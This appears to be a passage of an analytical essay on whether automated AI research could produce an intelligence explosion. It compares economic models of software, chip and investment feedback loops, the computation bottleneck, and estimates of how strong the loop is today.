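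Tadepalli estimates k from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. METR has already put one model's horizon at 16 hours or more, so future automation depends on tasks longer than almost any in the sample. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers k from 1.31 to 0.52 and lowers capability returns to about 1.4.

Tadepalli also assumes that each doubling of the horizon automates the same proportion of the remaining work. If 5 per cent of research always had to be done by people, the capability condition would eventually fail. But with σ at 0.5 and enough AI labour, research could still grow 400-fold before reaching its limit. Failing the condition would therefore rule out endless acceleration, but not a very fast takeoff.

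### Improvements that run out

The efficiency condition also assumes constant returns, although some improvements have a clear limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its top speed, so it can become at most twice as fast. Similarly, by Amdahl's law, if AI improves only half of the computation needed for a task, total efficiency can at most double. With limits like these, growth would speed up for a while and look self-sustaining, then slow down.

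Davidson and Houlden allow for this by making r fall as software approaches its limits. Tadepalli's version keeps the returns constant, so the infinity it reaches in finite time is a property of the equations rather than a forecast. Computation for training and experiments also never limits progress in his model, because the model includes only the computation used to run AI researchers.

The model also omits factors that could make an explosion more likely. In the model, people always keep some tasks, so it does not cover fully automated research. It can represent AI with better judgement than any person about what to research only as higher efficiency. Within each task, it treats a single excellent piece of work as equal to a large amount of adequate work. Tadepalli's objection to single-number models therefore still applies there, although Tadepalli considers the assumption more acceptable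 for one task than for research as a whole.

### One technology level behind both gains

In Tadepalli's model, efficiency and capability always rise together because both depend on the technology level, A. With the baseline inputs, each doubling of efficiency comes with a fall of about 58 per cent in the share of tasks that only humans can do. Both gains lead to more research, which raises A further. But the model does not explain why the same advances should make AI both cheaper to run and able to do new tasks, or why the share should fall by the same proportion with each doubling.

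In practice, developers can choose between efficiency and capability to some extent, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A company short of AI labour could make its models cheaper, while one held back by tasks that only humans can do could work on new abilities. If researchers could switch easily between these goals, strength in one might help overcome weakness in the other. The model rules this out by fixing η and μ.

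Tadepalli proposes that governments wanting to prevent an explosion could limit efficiency progress, because efficiency is usually the weaker condition. At the baseline, lowering efficiency returns by about 6 per cent would be enough. But because developers have this choice, regulators might find it hard to restrict efficiency without also affecting capability.

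## Software, chips and investment as linked feedback loops

Tadepalli's model, in which efficiency and capability must both keep improving, holds the stock of chips fixed. But AI could also help design better chips, build more of them and earn the money to pay for them. Each of these is another feedback loop, and loops too weak to sustain an acceleration separately may be strong enough together.

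*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the methods developers apply after the main training run. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them. These loops respectively raise the three factors in the energy half of Cannell's formula: intelligence per operation, operations per joule, and joules.

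| Loop | Main delay | Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude | Chance that the loop alone accelerates progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | 12 | 50% |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips | 6 | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 5 | 80% |

The percentages are rough guesses that ignore regulation and conflict. They rise to about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and about 90 per cent for all three loops.

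The slowest loop gets the highest chance because its returns are the easiest to predict. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so growth is at least exponential unless materials run short. Any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate. For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of research has produced about five doublings of computation per dollar, close to the r of 4 to 5 for transistor density. They expect a lower figure if AI increases the amount of thinking but not the laboratory equipment.

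A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but replacing the existing stock of chips takes much longer. If the stock doubles every 12 months, factories need a year to make as many chips as already exist.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because AI companies can record their own researchers' work and test programs entirely on computers. Chip engineers rely more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists teach their apprentices. They expect robots to come last. In one scenario, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude, then slows until better chips arrive and make new software improvements possible.

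A software intelligence explosion could happen inside one company with enough chips, which is the kind of "local" explosion that Hanson doubts. An explosion that needed all three loops would involve factories, mines and power stations in many countries.

### How far each loop could go

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives the calculations behind these limits. For software, it estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. If an AI as good as the best human experts took 10^29 operations to train, matching the brain's efficiency would improve software by five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another four to ten because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

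The minimum energy needed to erase a bit limits how energy-efficient chips can be. At that minimum, a joule allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures. An operation on 8-bit numbers erases roughly ten bits, so a conventional chip could perform at most 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, but only about a 200-fold improvement seems possible with the present kind of chip.

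For chip production, Forethought estimated in 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. Their share could grow 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold, so the number of chips could grow 300,000-fold. Capturing all the Sun's energy would allow a further billion-fold increase.

Cannell would dispute the first two limits, since he expects only a few orders of magnitude from software. Forethought's limit for chips implies about a third of 10^-19 joules per operation, and Cannell already considers 10^-19 joules too little. The difference matters most for software. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective compute brings an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Twelve orders of magnitude would therefore bring four such advances, and three would bring only one.

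### Multiplying along a loop and adding across loops

Cunningham and colleagues work out when several loops together produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without any increase in inputs from outside the loops. They avoid the more common term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any feedback and others only for fully autonomous improvement (METR, 2026).

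One way to model feedback loops is to measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of separate loops add up. In this model, progress accelerates if the total is above one.

In this invented example, none of the three loops is strong enough alone:

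1. Training algorithms that are 1 per cent more efficient make models 1 per cent more capable, and so does 1 per cent more training computation.
2. Models that are 1 per cent more capable speed up the discovery of better algorithms by 0.5 per cent.
3. They also raise the company's revenue by 0.3 per cent, so it adds computation of every kind 0.3 per cent faster.
4. With 1 per cent more computation for experiments and AI researchers, discovery is 1 per cent faster.

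The three loops have a total strength of 1.1. The research loop runs from algorithms to capability to discovery, with a strength of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The training loop runs from capability to revenue to training computation and back to capability, with a strength of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. In the third loop, better algorithms raise capability and revenue, and the revenue pays for more research computation, giving a strength of 1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

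The example assumes that the same effort always adds the same amount to algorithmic efficiency, however much researchers have already improved it. If new ideas get harder to find, so that the same effort adds less as algorithms improve, the two loops that pass through algorithms become weaker.

Solving the equations for this example gives the long-run change in the time that algorithmic efficiency takes to double.

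| Loops at work | Total strength | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.5 | 41% longer |
| Research and training computation | 0.8 | 12% longer |
| Research and research computation | 0.8 | 7% longer |
| All three | 1.1 | 3% shorter |

With all three loops, progress therefore speeds up instead of slowing down, but very gradually. Its pace doubles only after about 22 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, a four-million-fold gain that would use up more than half of Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude. The calculation also ignores delays. A company can use a better algorithm within months but may wait years for a new data centre, so at first only the research loop would have much effect.

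The rule builds on a more general model of research across many sectors of the economy, presented in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

The economic loops depend on whether better AI brings in more money. The revenue of leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but most of their budgets come from investors, who could change their minds. AI's effect on the wider economy is still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. More money also does not always lead to more chips. Local opposition led to the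 cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Why an acceleration can stop

The sum of the loops' elasticities describes only small changes from the present position, so it doesn't contradict Tadepalli's model, in which strength in one condition can't make up for weakness in the other. If two inputs are complements, the elasticity of the more plentiful one falls as it grows, and a total that starts above one can drop below one.

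Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes that are both necessary and whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Suppose a training run takes 100 units of computation, 10 for one process and 90 for another, and AI helps improve only the larger one. Suppose also that the larger process improves at a rate proportional to the square of overall efficiency. On its own, it would follow Moravec's equation with q = 2, which runs to infinity, but the smaller process prevents this.

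| Efficiency of the larger process | Total computation | Overall efficiency | Percentage growth rate of overall efficiency (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 55 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4.5 | 30 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 20 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 15 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| 90 | 11 | 9.1 | 0.1 |

Progress accelerates until overall efficiency has roughly tripled and then slows down, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Overall efficiency cannot rise more than tenfold unless the smaller process improves too. To anyone who measured progress only during the first two doublings, it would look like an intelligence explosion.

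Growth spurts are likely because AI is better at some kinds of research than others. It can quickly test whether a change makes a program run faster, but judging a new model design requires expensive training runs. Some direct evidence comes from a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are better evidence of the overall pattern than of the exact point at which returns fall.

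### Narrow and broad capabilities

An acceleration may also be limited to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The research loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at optimising its own training while hardly improving at, say, managing a construction project.

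Broad capabilities accelerate only if gains in algorithmic efficiency keep carrying over to them. Suppose the loops have a total strength of 1.2, but the elasticity of broad capabilities to efficiency falls by 0.3 per cent with each 1 per cent gain in efficiency. The strength for broad capabilities is then 1.2 minus 0.3, or 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates but broad capabilities do not. The economic loops would also weaken, since many customers pay for broad capabilities.

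AI progress can be uneven. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, notes that OpenAI's AI produced a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, but that AI still fails in surprising ways at tasks people find straightforward. Proofs are easy to check, so AI can practise on them without human help. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI research resembles mathematics in this respect and that AI may soon improve at it just as suddenly. This seems plausible for making code faster, but less so for research whose value only becomes clear after a very large experiment.

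### Can researchers replace experiments?

If AI supplied unlimited research labour, a company would still need computation for experiments. Whether this stops a software intelligence explosion depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and research computation. Whitfill and Wu conclude that if σ is below one, an explosion is possible only if progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, a condition they consider implausible.

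Their estimates of σ, 2.58 for raw computation and about zero for large experiments, come from how AI companies responded to falling computing prices. If computation becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with a σ of 1 uses ten times as much per employee. With a σ of 2.58, it uses about 380 times as much, and with a σ of zero, it uses the same amount as before.

The two estimates are far apart because the computation needed for the largest models grew faster than its price fell. If the price falls to a tenth while the largest models need 100 times as much computation, an experiment at nearly full scale costs ten times more. Companies' rising spending on computation then looks like a switch from labour to something cheaper if researchers count raw computation, but like paying more for something indispensable if they count large experiments.

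| Data | σ for raw computation | σ for large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies, 2014–2024 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimates for large experiments stay low in every check, but they all depend on an assumed one-to-three ratio of research to training computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its research and development computation in 2024 on work other than final training runs, which implies a ratio of nine to one. A constant error of this size would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over time would. The estimate for raw computation is also uncertain, since one reasonable change in how Whitfill and Wu measured prices lowers it to about one.

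### Replies to the computation objection

Researchers at Epoch AI have instead used estimates of σ from other industries. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity between labour and capital at about 0.7. If labour and computation have equal weight, unlimited labour can speed up research by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | Greatest possible speed-up with fixed computation |
|---|---|
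| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | about 30 |
| 0.87 | about 100 |
| 1 | no limit |

Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that studies of manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. The ratio of labour to capital in those studies typically varies about twofold, while automation could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them faster or more intelligent. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median estimate was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company, rather than the median one.

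Davidson also argues that the supply of experiments isn't fixed, because if algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. Algorithmic progress did not slow down, which suggests that sceptics would be wrong to count only experiments near the size of the largest models.

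That answer is good but not conclusive evidence against a strict limit. Some of the measured progress came from methods that work better at larger scale, so growing training runs may have hidden a slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computation. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. They add that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected computation to grow. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work in small runs.

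Davidson also replies that a limit below about ten is implausible, because it would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make progress ten times as fast, even by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and learning more from small ones. This argument relies on judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, rather than on measurement. Davidson adds that AI needs only one route to improvement that uses little computation, though the routes may share an obstacle, like those around Cannell's limits.

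Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, so computation would not matter much until late in an explosion. But the two ends of that range give different results fairly early. With a thousand times as much labour, research speeds up about 32-fold if σ is 1 and tenfold if it is 0.83. With 100,000 times as much, the speed-ups are about 316-fold and 20-fold. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training computation will grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

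### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ by asking how much more productive research becomes when AI improves. Their threshold is a 15 per cent rise in research productivity for each point gained on Epoch AI's capabilities index. It rests on an estimate that models gain about one point for every 15 per cent increase in effective training computation. It also assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. This makes the returns to research equal to one, so a 15 per cent gain in efficiency takes 15 per cent more research. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching models would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15 per cent to meet the threshold.

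The actual effect is probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at that time found no clear benefit from AI, but Anthropic's staff later reported being about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, while 15 per cent per point would have required a nearly 12-fold gain.

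The 15 per cent threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9 per cent figure. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent figure, and the loop is already strong enough. If efficiency triples and research effort grows ninefold, the threshold rises to 31 per cent. Research effort may well be growing faster than before, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of research computation used by its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

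The effect per point also seems to be rising. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic's employees claimed a 12-fold productivity gain in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If research itself had become twice as productive, the loop would pass the 15 per cent threshold as long as the new model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. But informal estimates of personal productivity are weak evidence that research productivity doubled.

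### Why Naam expects a weaker loop

Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies that it would need to be only 1.8 times stronger. Both compare the loop with the same threshold, so they disagree about how strong the loop is now.

Part of Naam's evidence is OpenAI's data on AI agents in research. At an 80 per cent success rate without human help, the agents could handle tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from benchmarks would have suggested about four hours for one of OpenAI's models, 16 times as long. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ. The comparison is also a poor measure of productivity, because an agent that needs one correction during a four-hour task can still save a researcher most of that time.

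Naam's other main argument is that returns diminish at every step. Each gain in AI capability speeds up research by less than the one before, and each further advance needs more computation and money. Naam adds in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly calls it implausible that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, though its author still expects automated research to lead to an explosion.

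If the loop has only a fifth to a tenth of the strength it needs, AI would have made research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, rather than four times. The two estimates could differ simply because speeding up a researcher's tasks doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same factor. By Amdahl's law, making half of the work four times as fast makes the whole only 1.6 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues themselves consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

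The pace of progress offers another check on the loop's strength, L. A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress, because each 1 per cent gain leads to a further gain of L per cent, then L² per cent, and so on. If outside inputs keep growing steadily, progress eventually becomes 1/(1 − L) times as fast as it would be without the loop. METR's November report on Anthropic put progress at about 1.9 times its earlier pace with AI's help and about 1.2 times without it, so AI made progress roughly 1.6 times as fast.

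| Basis of the estimate | Strength of the loop, L | Increase needed to reach one | Eventual speed-up from the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1–0.2 | 5–10 times | 1.1–1.25 times |
| Survey of technical workers | 0.14–0.28 | 3.5–7 times | 1.2–1.4 times |
| METR's report on Anthropic | 0.4 | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff | 0.56 | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |

The figure based on METR's report may be too low, because a loop that has only recently become strong has not yet had its full effect. It may also be too high, because greater use of computation may explain some of the progress. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) cites critics who point out that Anthropic's spending on computation has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR is confident that training computation was not the cause, but more computation for experiments could still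 have contributed. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

METR's result weakens Naam's argument that there was no sign of an acceleration. All four estimates are below one, but they describe the loop in 2025 and 2026, when people still directed the research. METR saw no major shortage of ideas, computation or data that would stop progress at Anthropic in the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the 11 weeks.
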